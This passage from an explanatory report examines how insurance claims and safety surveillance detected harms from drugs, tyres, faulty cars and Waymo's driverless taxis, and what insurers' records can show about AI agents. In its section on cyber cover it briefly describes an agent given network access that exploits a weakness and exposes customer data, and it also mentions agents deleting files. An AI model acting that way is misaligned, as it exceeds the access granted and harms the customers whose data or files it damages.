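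Another possible explanation for the sustained rise in Boston is a change in how doctors defined a heart attack. In September 2000, European and American cardiology societies published a new definition based on blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. These tests detect smaller injuries than older tests, so the new definition counted as heart attacks some cases that doctors would previously have diagnosed as angina. Hospitals did not all switch at once. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), a study of rofecoxib led by a US government scientist, included some heart attacks that doctors had confirmed with troponin and others they had confirmed with an older test. The rise in Boston began in November 2000, two months after the new definition appeared. Brownstein and colleagues note that the naproxen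 trial was published that month, but they do not discuss troponin.

The new definition can't explain why the rate came down again, since doctors kept using it. Brownstein and colleagues find the return to baseline after the withdrawal especially convincing, but the fall started too early for the withdrawal to fully explain it. Heart attack cases dropped by 14% in 2004, although rofecoxib was on sale for nine months of that year. The rate was also lower in 2004 than in 1999, even though Americans filled 38 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 2004 and 22 million in 1999. Massachusetts banned smoking in workplaces in July 2004 and more people were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, so heart attacks may have been falling anyway.

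The patients' ages don't fit well either. The average age of Boston's heart attack patients was about a year lower while rofecoxib was on sale, which Brownstein and colleagues interpret as a sign that the drug was making heart attacks happen earlier. But the British rofecoxib users who had heart attacks, strokes or heart failure were 74 on average, while the Boston patients were about 66. Extra cases among people that old should have raised the Boston average.

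The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because its yearly counts add up to 36,848 heart attack patients by the end of 2005, but it reports only 30,603 admissions for a slightly longer period.

The trials leave little doubt that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. The Boston totals add little to that evidence, because hospital growth and a new blood test could have produced a rise of similar size. Brownstein and colleagues present the method as a way to support an existing suspicion, and warn that anyone using it to scan many drugs would have to deal with false alarms.

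### What Sentinel has found

In 2007, Congress ordered the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system that would actively search health data for drug risks. The FDA says this system, Sentinel, officially launched in February 2016 after a pilot phase. Sentinel sends the same analysis program to many insurers, which run it on their own files and return only summaries. The Sentinel Initiative (2025) reports 138.7 million people whose new claims are still being added, along with 1.5 billion person-years of past data and 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings.

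Sentinel has more than enough data to detect a small rise in a common illness. Under the formula for data with a usage flag, detecting a relative risk of 1.18 with 80% power requires about 242 expected heart attacks, or 27,000 person-years at the European rate of 0.9% a year. If 1% of Sentinel's current members took the drug, they would accumulate that many person-years in about a week. However, differences between users and non-users could easily cause an 18% rise, and more data would not remove those differences.

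Since 2016, more than 120 of Sentinel's drug studies have contributed to FDA actions or discussions, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) covers 86 studies, which contributed to one product withdrawal, four label changes and five reviews of new drug applications. Another 17 studies helped the FDA decide that it did not need to act.

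Most of this work began with a suspicion that came from outside the claims data. For example, FDA staff read a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low after treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that doctors also use for some birthmarks. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. Based on those results and other evidence, the FDA added a warning to the whole class. Claims also helped the FDA decide to end special restrictions on alosetron, after Sentinel data showed that a bowel complication of the drug was about as common as the label stated.

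Sentinel also looks for harms that nobody suspects, which is harder. It uses software called TreeScan, which arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups down to single codes, and checks every branch for more cases than expected. In 2022, the FDA tried TreeScan on three drugs. For semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic, the alerts included nausea, diarrhoea, obesity and sleep apnoea. These were either known side effects or conditions that the patients probably already had. The FDA then made such scans routine for widely used new drugs. By the 2025 assessment, two scans had produced alerts that justified a formal investigation, and the FDA closed both investigations at the first stage.

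Sentinel's open-ended searches had therefore yet to produce a confirmed new danger. That could mean the drugs were safe, since trials had already identified most of their common side effects, but the drugs' risks are not all known. *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* (Coffey, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after an internal investigation, the FDA ordered a warning about a rare eye disorder on 12 drugs of semaglutide's class. The alerts that Sentinel Operations Center lists for the 2022 scan include no eye disorder.

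The FDA also keeps a record of questions that Sentinel's main system can't answer. From 2022 to 2024, the agency judged the system insufficient for 134 safety concerns, nearly all of which arose before a drug's approval. Many involved unexpected problems in pregnancy. For the rest, the most common obstacles were billing codes that identified the illness poorly and claims that lacked the necessary clinical detail. In a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, for example, billing data captured mechanical ventilation adequately, but researchers needed nurses' notes to find many of the patients who had received extra oxygen.

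To fill such gaps, researchers have linked claims to medical records for more than 25 million patients, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Improving the surveillance of medical product safety* (2024). That is less than a fifth as many people as in the main system, so rare harms are harder to detect in the linked data.

### What carries over to AI

Health records would capture injuries from AI just as they capture injuries from drugs, but there is no equivalent of the pharmacy claim, which identifies a product, a dose, a date and a person. No comparable record connects a patient with a chatbot or a policyholder with an agent, so researchers would have to compare totals, as in Boston. Dilution would be less of a problem for a widely used AI system than for rofecoxib. If half the population used a system that raised the risk of some illness by 18%, total cases would rise by 9% instead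 of a fraction of a percent. But a 9% rise is about the same as the Boston rise in heart attacks as a share of admissions, which is difficult to explain even 20 years later and with prescription counts.

Disproportionality analysis might transfer more easily, because it doesn't require knowing how much each agent is used. An analyst could check whether deleted files make up a larger share of the reports about one coding agent than of the reports about its competitors. This would require thousands of reports in a consistent format, but the Agent Incident Registry has 487 records. The method would also work best for failures that users readily blame on the agent. Users would be no more likely to blame an agent for a duplicate payment to a supplier than doctors were to blame rofecoxib for a heart attack.

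Drugs also go through randomised trials, and these provided the decisive evidence against rofecoxib. Most AI agents have no equivalent, but developers could create one more easily than drug companies can. They often release a new version to some customers before others. If they chose those customers at random and insurers could match them to policies, a difference in claims between the two groups would be nearly as convincing as a trial. However, the groups would have to stay on different versions long enough for claims to arrive. That may be difficult because developers may replace an AI model within months, whereas rofecoxib stayed the same for five years.

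Researchers have already proposed a version of pharmacovigilance for AI. Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, introduced the word *algorithmovigilance* in 2021 for the monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran et al., 2024) discusses which drug safety methods could be adapted to AI systems, mainly in medicine. Hospitals are a sensible place to start, because a hospital knows which algorithms it has installed and can log each use in the patient's record. But it has no record of what patients ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home.

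## What have insurance claims revealed about defective and self-driving cars?

A motor insurance claim, much like a pharmacy claim, can be linked to a specific product. Every modern car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), which encodes its maker, model and year, and the insurer keeps that number in the policy record. Researchers have used such records to compare braking systems and, more recently, to test whether self-driving taxis cause less damage than human drivers. The best-known warning, however, came from one analyst who noticed a pattern in his company's files.

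### State Farm's warning about Firestone tyres

In July 1998, Samuel Boyden, a researcher at State Farm, America's largest car insurer, e-mailed the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about 21 failures of one type of Firestone tyre. Fourteen were on Ford Explorers, a popular SUV. The tread was separating from the steel belts beneath it, which could make a driver lose control at speed.

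According to Insurance Journal (2000), State Farm sought reimbursement for its policyholders when a tyre was at fault. The company therefore had a financial reason to find out whether a tyre had caused a crash, a detail its staff might otherwise have left out of the file.

The House Committee on Commerce (2001) published the record of two hearings on what happened next. Its investigators found Boyden's e-mail in a file at NHTSA, and the agency had apparently never replied. He phoned in 1999 to report 10 more failures from 1998, and phoned again to report 35 from 1999. NHTSA had no record of either call.

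Sue Bailey, who had run NHTSA for three weeks, first testified that an official had analysed the e-mail and that the agency had a memo from the time. She corrected this later in the hearing. Someone at NHTSA had written the memo in August 2000 to reconstruct events, and the official didn't remember receiving or analysing the e-mail. NHTSA could have opened an initial assessment in 1998, but there is no evidence that anyone considered doing so.

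Bailey also argued that the e-mail described only a few failures a year, while Firestone had made more than 40 million of the tyres. But this compares one insurer's claims with the whole country's tyres. It also gives no baseline for how many tread separations State Farm normally saw with other tyres. According to Just Auto, a researcher named Robertson later looked for a baseline in fatal crashes of the Jeep Cherokee, a similar vehicle that never came with these tyres.

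The phone calls contained stronger evidence than the e-mail. If the first 21 failures happened over six years, the average was 3.5 a year, so 35 in 1999 was a tenfold rise. The MaxSPRT statistic for 35 events with 3.5 expected is 49, and the alarm threshold would be around 4. Some of the rise probably happened because more of the tyres were on the road and Boyden was now looking for failures. Firestone's own claims rose from 384 in 1998 to 772 in 1999.

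Those claims were much better evidence than State Farm's. Firestone had been collecting them since 1992, when there were 16. The committee found that Firestone shared none of this information with NHTSA and that NHTSA apparently didn't ask for it until 2000. By May of that year, NHTSA knew of only 90 complaints, including reports of four deaths.

Firestone could also have used the claims to find where the problem was worst. Its factory in Decatur, Illinois, made 17% to 18% of the tyres in question but accounted for 57% of the separations in 1999. Dividing each group's share of separations by its share of production gives about 3.3 for Decatur and 0.5 for the other factories, so a Decatur tyre was about six times as likely to fail as one made elsewhere. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, but it assumes that tyres from different factories were of similar age and had similar use.

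Foreign evidence didn't reach NHTSA either. Ford dealers in Saudi Arabia had complained about the tyres since 1997, and Ford replaced at least 40,000 there, but the law didn't require the company to tell NHTSA. Some members of Congress blamed the agency's inaction on budget cuts of about a third since 1980. Bailey put more weight on its lack of access to claims and foreign data.

NHTSA finally paid attention after KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast an investigation of the tyres in February 2000 and viewers began phoning the agency with complaints. Firestone announced the recall on 9 August 2000, 25 months after Boyden's e-mail. It covered 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

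As with rofecoxib, the number of reported cases rose sharply after the product was withdrawn. NHTSA was investigating at least 62 deaths on 15 August, 103 around the time of the September hearings, and more than 200 by October 2001. Many of the additional deaths probably happened in earlier crashes that families, lawyers and police had not connected with the tyres.

### What manufacturers now have to report

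Congress responded in October 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Until then, NHTSA had relied mainly on complaints from drivers, and most drivers complained to the manufacturer instead. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) found that NHTSA's database held less than 10% of the complaints that manufacturers received. In one case, a manufacturer had 1,411 complaints about transmission failures that could cause fires, while NHTSA had 32.

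NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) set out early-warning rules under which larger vehicle manufacturers must report every three months. They list claims and notices involving deaths or injuries, and give totals for property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of faults from dealers and company staff). They break these totals down by model, model year and the part that failed. Manufacturers also report how many vehicles they made, so NHTSA can calculate rates per vehicle. Tyre makers file a shorter set of figures, and small manufacturers report much less.

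Warranty claims can be especially useful because a product may fail many times before it hurts anyone. By 2000, owners had returned one in every 400 tyres made at Firestone's Decatur plant in 1995 because the tread had separated. That is a high rate for a dangerous failure, and Firestone could have calculated it without investigating any crashes.

NHTSA runs statistical tests on the reports to find unusual numbers, and its analysts read individual complaints. At the time of the 2002 review, NHTSA received more than 34,000 complaints a year. Each analyst had to read about 200 a week, which left 12 minutes to check each one, search for similar complaints and decide whether to recommend an investigation. NHTSA had no set method for deciding. It opened an investigation after three complaints in a year about one suspension fault, but not after three complaints in four months about a similar fault.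 It also never investigated 153 complaints about fires, smoke or melting in the steering columns of two models.

The TREAD Act does not require insurers to report anything, even though an insurer gave the first warning about Firestone. NHTSA studied whether it could use insurance data and concluded that some of it might help, such as claims for fires without a crash. Those claims are presumably easier to interpret because the driver can't have caused the fire by hitting something.

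The early-warning reports seem to have contributed to some recalls. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* describes a later recall of 250,000 Bridgestone tyres, reportedly prompted by unfavourable early-warning data. Bridgestone had made the tyres between 1998 and 2002, and estimated that only 27,000 were still in service. If the tyres were dangerous, the recall came too late for most of them, because they had already worn out or failed.

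### The ignition switch that the reports missed

Early-warning reports didn't lead NHTSA to a defective ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars. The switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2015) reported that GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States since February 2014. The defect was linked to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

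NHTSA had received data on the defect as early as 2003, according to Automotive Fleet's summary of the audit. In 2007, its staff looked at cases in which GM airbags had failed to open, but decided not to investigate and did not identify the switch as the problem.

One reason was how manufacturers classified the failures. The early-warning rules sort reports into 24 broad categories, which National Law Review says often led to inconsistent reporting. A driver whose switch slipped might complain that the engine had stalled, the steering had gone heavy or the airbag hadn't opened.

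Whether a defect stands out in complaint counts can depend on how people code the reports. Suppose NHTSA normally receives 40 reports about a model in each of four categories, and a faulty switch causes 24 more. If people code all 24 under one category, its total rises to 64, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the baseline. If they split the 24 equally, each category rises to 46, less than one standard deviation above the baseline. Even adding the four categories together gives an excess of only 1.9 standard deviations, because the total also includes all the ordinary reports.

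The 2015 audit also criticised NHTSA's statistical tests because the agency had not established a baseline for them. Bailey's argument about 40 million tyres had shown the same problem 15 years earlier, and more data had not solved it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that the agency still had not fully implemented its process for identifying and investigating defects.

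### Comparing cars by their claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which American insurers fund, compares claims across many companies. Insurers send it records of policies and claims, and it uses vehicle identification numbers to identify each car's model and, where possible, its safety features. It calculates claim frequency as claims per *insured vehicle year*, the motor equivalent of a policy-year.

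HLDI calculates this separately for each type of cover. Collision insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own car, property damage liability insurance pays for damage to other people's property, and bodily injury liability insurance pays for injuries to other people. These distinctions help show what a safety feature does. A system that keeps a car from hitting the one in front should reduce property damage liability claims but have little effect on claims for hail damage.

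Sports car drivers differ from minivan drivers, so HLDI also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age and sex, the state, and population density. These adjustments remove some of the differences between adopters and non-adopters, but they can't account for how carefully someone drives.

In 2011, HLDI published an early result on City Safety, a Volvo system that brakes automatically at low speed if the car is about to hit slow or stopped traffic. The system was standard on the XC60, so HLDI could tell from the model alone which cars had it. The XC60 had 27% fewer property damage liability claims per insured vehicle year than other midsize luxury SUVs. Two years later, with more data, HLDI estimated a reduction of about 15%. The early estimates for drugs also tended to shrink.

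Some of the difference could be due to the sort of person who buys a Volvo. Still, the fall was in the kind of claim that City Safety should prevent, and drivers didn't have to remember to switch it on.

Many other driver assistance systems are harder to study because the VIN can show at most that a car has the system, not whether the driver was using it. If drivers used a system for a tenth of their miles and it halved their crashes during those miles, total claims would fall by only about 5%.

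### Liability claims against self-driving taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis avoid this problem because the system does all the driving and one company operates the whole fleet. Waymo has worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, to compare the taxis' liability claims with those of human drivers. These studies are the closest anyone has come to using insurance claims to measure a deployed AI system.

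*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) examined Waymo's first 3.8 million miles without a human driver. It compared Waymo's claims per million miles with a benchmark that Swiss Re calculated from private cars, matched by ZIP code to the areas where Waymo operated. A 2024 study extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) reports that its human benchmark used more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

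The ranges in this table come from the Poisson distribution and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Property damage claims | 3 | 9 |
| Expected from human drivers | 12 | 78 |
| Reduction (95% range) | 76% (29% to 95%) | 88% (78% to 95%) |
| Bodily injury claims | 0 | 2 |
| Expected from human drivers | 4 | 26 |
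| Reduction (95% range) | 100% (12% to 100%) | 92% (72% to 99%) |

The first study was too small to show much about injuries. About four claims were expected, so even drivers no safer than average would have had none about 1.5% of the time, and the true reduction could have been small. The second study leaves little doubt that Waymo had fewer claims than the benchmark, but its injury estimate still depends on two claims, both of which were open when Waymo announced the result.

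Many people drive old cars, which makes the average human driver an easier benchmark to beat. The 2024 study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars that have driver assistance. Waymo's property damage claims were 86% lower and its bodily injury claims were 90% lower, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the reduction

Waymo and Swiss Re employees wrote the studies. One author, Tilia Gode, is Waymo's head of risk and insurance. Waymo has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the claims records are private. An independent check would be valuable, though none of this is evidence that the result is wrong.

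Liability claims are also an indirect measure of who caused a crash. Gode herself told NBC Bay Area that they are "not a perfect metric", because insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than responsibility. Waymo's cars record their surroundings in detail, so the company may be better than an ordinary driver at disproving a weak claim, which would make its cars look safer than they are. But people might be more willing to claim against a large company than against another driver, which would make the cars look less safe than they are.

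A private car's policy also shows where the owner keeps the car but not where they drive it. People in the benchmark sometimes drove on motorways, while Waymo's driverless cars did not during this period. Motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them probably made the human drivers look safer.

### An independent check using crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organisation, used a different method to test Waymo's safety. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas.

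Crash records for self-driving cars and human drivers were hard to compare because companies had to report very minor contact, while many human drivers never report a crash. The researchers started with 1,692 company reports. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded two that lacked enough information and any that were not crashes on public roads under automated control, which left 736. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars driving without a human.

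Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes.

This variation could have distorted the overall figure, since Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives a total of about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, a 67% reduction, so the mix of cities barely changes the overall figure.

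The studies that found a 68% fall in crashes and an 88% fall in property damage claims measured different things. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash, including those in which somebody else hit the Waymo car, while a liability claim usually alleges that Waymo was responsible. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are mainly responsible for about half the crashes they are in, their rate is about 2 per million miles, and Waymo's is 90% lower. This rough calculation suggests that the claims and the crash reports show much the same reduction.

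Crashes that caused injuries were 81% less common with Waymo. Part of that difference arises because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. An empty car can still injure other people. Having fewer people in cars who could be hurt benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Human drivers in these areas were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which comes to only 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

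The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drive. General Motors' Cruise, for example, had 50 crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but it didn't publish its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Reading every crash description by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow.

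### What insurers still want to know

The published claims evidence covers only about an eighth of the miles Waymo had driven without a human driver by February 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (June 2026) still relies on the 25.3 million-mile study for its claims results. It reports that Waymo's driverless mileage had reached 170.7 million by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

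Waymo has updated its crash figures more often. In September 2026, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported the company's latest comparison with human drivers, which covers crashes rather than insurance claims.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers charge different rates for automated miles. An insurer can't use a low crash rate in four cities to work out what a damaged sensor costs to replace or how the cars will perform in heavy snow.

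The cost of each claim could matter more than the number of claims. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that fewer injuries may not reduce the industry's liability losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is an exceptionally large jury award. In the 2024 study, Waymo had two bodily injury claims where human drivers would have had 26, so the total cost would be the same if Waymo's average claim cost 13 times as much. One very large award could therefore cancel the savings from injuring fewer people.

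A good safety record also makes it harder to notice when a system gets worse. Suppose a software update increases Waymo's property damage claims by 20%. At the 2024 study's rate of nine claims in 25.3 million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 550 million miles to reach the 196 expected claims needed to detect the change, more than two and a half times the distance it had driven by February 2026. Crashes that people would report to the police are more common, so using them instead would reduce the distance to about 150 million miles. Even then, Waymo might have updated the software many times before anyone could measure the effect of one update.

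### What a software agent lacks

Car insurance data work well for this purpose mainly because of rules and equipment that exist for other reasons and mostly have no equivalent for AI agents.

| | Cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The VIN appears in the policy and the claim file | No standard number identifies the agent or its version |
| **Exposure** | Cars have odometers, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage | Developers keep logs, but insurers rarely see them |
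| **Insurance** | Nearly every US state requires drivers to have liability cover | The law generally doesn't require cover for an agent |
| **Visible harm** | The people in a crash usually know it happened | A wrong payment or missed deduction may go unnoticed |

The lack of an identification number for AI agents is probably the most serious gap. Tyres carry codes for the factory and week of manufacture, so Firestone's failures could be traced to Decatur. NHTSA later also used manufacturing dates and made an initial decision that certain tyres made before May 1998 were defective. If 21 accounting firms claimed for the same unusual bookkeeping error, their insurer might not know that they all used the same agent. An insurer could ask for the agent's name and version on the claim form, but many firms would not know which model their software used on the day of the error.

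Agents also lack a unit of use as consistent as the mile. A mile on a quiet road differs from a mile in central San Francisco, but requests to an agent vary far more.

Because car insurance is compulsory, claims data include both careless and careful drivers. If firms could choose whether to insure their AI agents, the most cautious firms might be the most likely to buy insurance, and the claims would make agents look safer than they are. The claims could also make agents look more dangerous than they are, if firms bought insurance because they expected trouble.

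A law could require both insurance and a version number, but it could not ensure that people notice the harm. Waymo's claims are informative because a driver with a dented door knows who hit it and wants the repair paid for, whereas the accounting client who overpaid $900 in tax might never notice.

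## What do insurers' claims records show about AI so far?

Insurers have confirmed few losses from AI so far. The most detailed account is *AI Risk*, a July 2026 article from Allianz Commercial, the part of the German insurer Allianz that covers companies. The article describes the claims picture as "relatively calm", but with a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part that nobody can prove.

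Allianz Commercial followed this with a report on 19 November 2026. According to the announcement, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), the company is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. These include accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who accuse executives of misleading them about AI. Allianz puts the possible cost of these cases to the insurance industry at about $100 million, apparently in total, but Hinton (2026) writes in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that each case could cost that much.

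AI would not rank among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss, but it rose from tenth place to second in Allianz's latest annual ranking of the risks that worry businesses.

The announcement doesn't give the number of AI claims or the number of policies that produced them, so nobody can calculate a claim frequency from it. Allianz can count claims when its records have a category for them. Allianz Commercial's *News and insights* page lists an October 2026 analysis of almost 8,000 business interruption claims, worth almost €7 billion, from the past five years.

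The November report sorts AI losses into four categories. The examples below come from Hinton's article.

| Category | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The system's own error causes the loss | A crash victim says a truck's driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is a material factor in a wider problem | Shareholders sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do |
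| AI-accelerated | Criminals use AI | A faked video call tricks an employee of the engineering firm Arup, which loses £20 million |
| AI-dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the loss worse | An outage stops a retailer's AI planning tools, and its warehouses switch to paper |

A bookkeeping agent's mistakes would fall into the first category. Neither Hinton nor the announcement describes a claim involving a routine error by an AI agent. An insurer that switched from counting only the first category to counting all four would report more AI losses, even if agents were becoming safer. The Census Bureau's estimate of AI use similarly jumped when the bureau reworded its question.

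### Why a claims file rarely mentions AI

Most insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they cover AI losses as they would any other loss of the same kind. Insurers call this *silent coverage*. Trout and colleagues think it accounts for the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

An accounting firm's professional liability policy, for example, normally pays for a wrong tax return whether a clerk or an AI agent prepared it. The claims handler has to find out what went wrong, whether the firm was responsible and how much the client lost, but has little reason to ask whether software did the work.

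State Farm had a reason to identify faulty tyres because it could try to recover the money it paid out. An insurer is less likely to recover money from an AI company. AI providers often disclaim responsibility for losses that follow from a failure, as Xu, Dai and colleagues note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026).

Even a claims handler who asked about AI might not get a useful answer. Hinton reports that employees often use public AI tools, or AI features inside ordinary software, without their employer's approval, so the firm may honestly believe that no AI was involved.

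Chubb, another large insurer, lists six types of insurance that a single AI incident might trigger, including *directors' and officers'* cover, which protects executives sued over how they ran a company. Agents make it harder to sort losses into these types. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as a break-in. But a company might give an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose customers' data, with no outside attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access. One insurer might record that loss under cyber and another as a technology error, which would split the evidence across categories, as happened with complaints about GM's ignition switch.

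AI-assisted crime is probably easier to find. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses, expects that cyber and crime policies will generally continue to cover such attacks. An analyst would at least know which claims to search, although the victim of a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it.

### Has anyone added a code for AI?

A cause-of-loss code for AI would help, but as of early December 2026 no insurer, regulator or statistical agent (an organisation that collects claims data for regulators) appears to have announced one for routine use. Hinton reports that most insurers are not set up to track AI claims. Allianz seems closest, because it is developing a way to classify AI claims by cause across all its types of insurance.

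In July 2026, ACORD, which sets data standards for the insurance industry, described how insurers could use its existing data model to record what AI agents do in their own operations, such as taking in a new claim and checking it for fraud (ACORD, 2026). There is apparently no industry standard for recording that an AI agent caused the loss behind a claim.

Trout and colleagues want ACORD and the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, to develop standard templates for AI claims. They also want American regulators to make insurers report separately on AI insurance, as they already do for cyber insurance. For policies that explicitly insure AI, these reports would include the number in force and how much insurers pay out compared with the premiums they collect. The reports would omit AI losses under silent coverage, where most of the exposure is.

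A code would also depend on accurate answers about whether AI was involved. If claims handlers used it only when AI's role was obvious, they would record the truck crash but miss the tax return.

### What exclusions do to the data

Some insurers are ending silent coverage by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance mainly covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and wrongs such as defamation. Gallagher, an insurance broker, summarises the forms:

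- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes only bodily injury and property damage.

The definition in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers machine-learning systems that can "create content or responses", including text and code. Trout and colleagues point out that this groups chatbots that answer questions with agents that act on their own. An analyst could not tell chatbot claims from agent claims by looking at which claims an insurer had rejected under the exclusion.

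It's unclear how many policies now contain these forms. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees a "major shift". Several insurers have written their own exclusions. US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far, according to Trout and colleagues. Claims Journal found, however, that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it.

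ISO's forms would have little effect on claims for bookkeeping errors, which usually fall under professional liability. But Gallagher notes that three insurers sought permission to exclude AI losses from professional liability policies too. Suppose the insurer with 196,000 policies added that exclusion. Its 9,800 policyholders who use the bookkeeping agent would normally make about 235 claims a year, compared with 196 if the agent had no effect. If three-quarters of the 235 claims arose from the agent's work, the insurer would reject 176 and pay 59.

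Paid claims among firms using the agent would then fall to 0.6 per 100 policy-years, compared with 2 among other firms. An analyst who looked only at paid claims would conclude that the agent had prevented 70% of losses, when it had increased them by 20%. Even if the insurer didn't record which firms used the agent, its total would be 3.5% below the baseline of 3,920 claims. That fall is 2.2 standard deviations, enough to pass the conventional test for statistical significance.

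The insurer could avoid this mistake by keeping full records of the claims it rejects. For a while, those records might be unusually informative, because an exclusion gives the claims handler a reason to find out whether AI caused the loss. A rejected claim would be one of the few insurance records to list AI as the cause. But firms and their brokers would soon learn that such claims fail and stop making them.

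### What explicit AI policies add

Other insurers explicitly cover AI, either through additions to existing policies, often with a lower payment limit, or through separate policies. According to Claims Journal, Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for problems such as invented facts and models that perform worse than promised. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million, but describe the policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

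These policies should produce much better records. Before paying, the insurer has to establish that AI caused the loss, and it will often know which system the customer uses because it asked before selling the policy.

Few firms have bought these policies, however. If 2% of the bookkeeping agent's 9,800 users bought one, there would be 196 policies. At the baseline frequency, they would produce about four claims a year, so the insurer would need about 50 years to accumulate the 196 expected claims needed to detect the agent's effect.

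Firms that buy optional cover are a self-selected group. Insurers would narrow that group further, because they have good reason to test an AI system before covering it and to turn away firms that supervise their systems badly.

Insurers could reach more ordinary firms by adding AI cover to policies those firms already buy. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, is adding explicit AI cover across its existing products. That could remove much of the self-selection, because firms would get the cover without asking for it. It would help analysts only if CFC also recorded which customers used AI and which claims involved it.

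Exclusions may eventually create demand for policies that explicitly cover AI. Trout and colleagues cite a prediction by Munich Re's head of AI insurance that companies will want to buy back the excluded cover. Some losses would then reappear in better records, but only for firms that bought the new policies. During the transition, a fall in recorded AI losses under one type of insurance could mean only that the losses had moved to another type or were no longer insured.

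### Surveys and other figures that do not count claims

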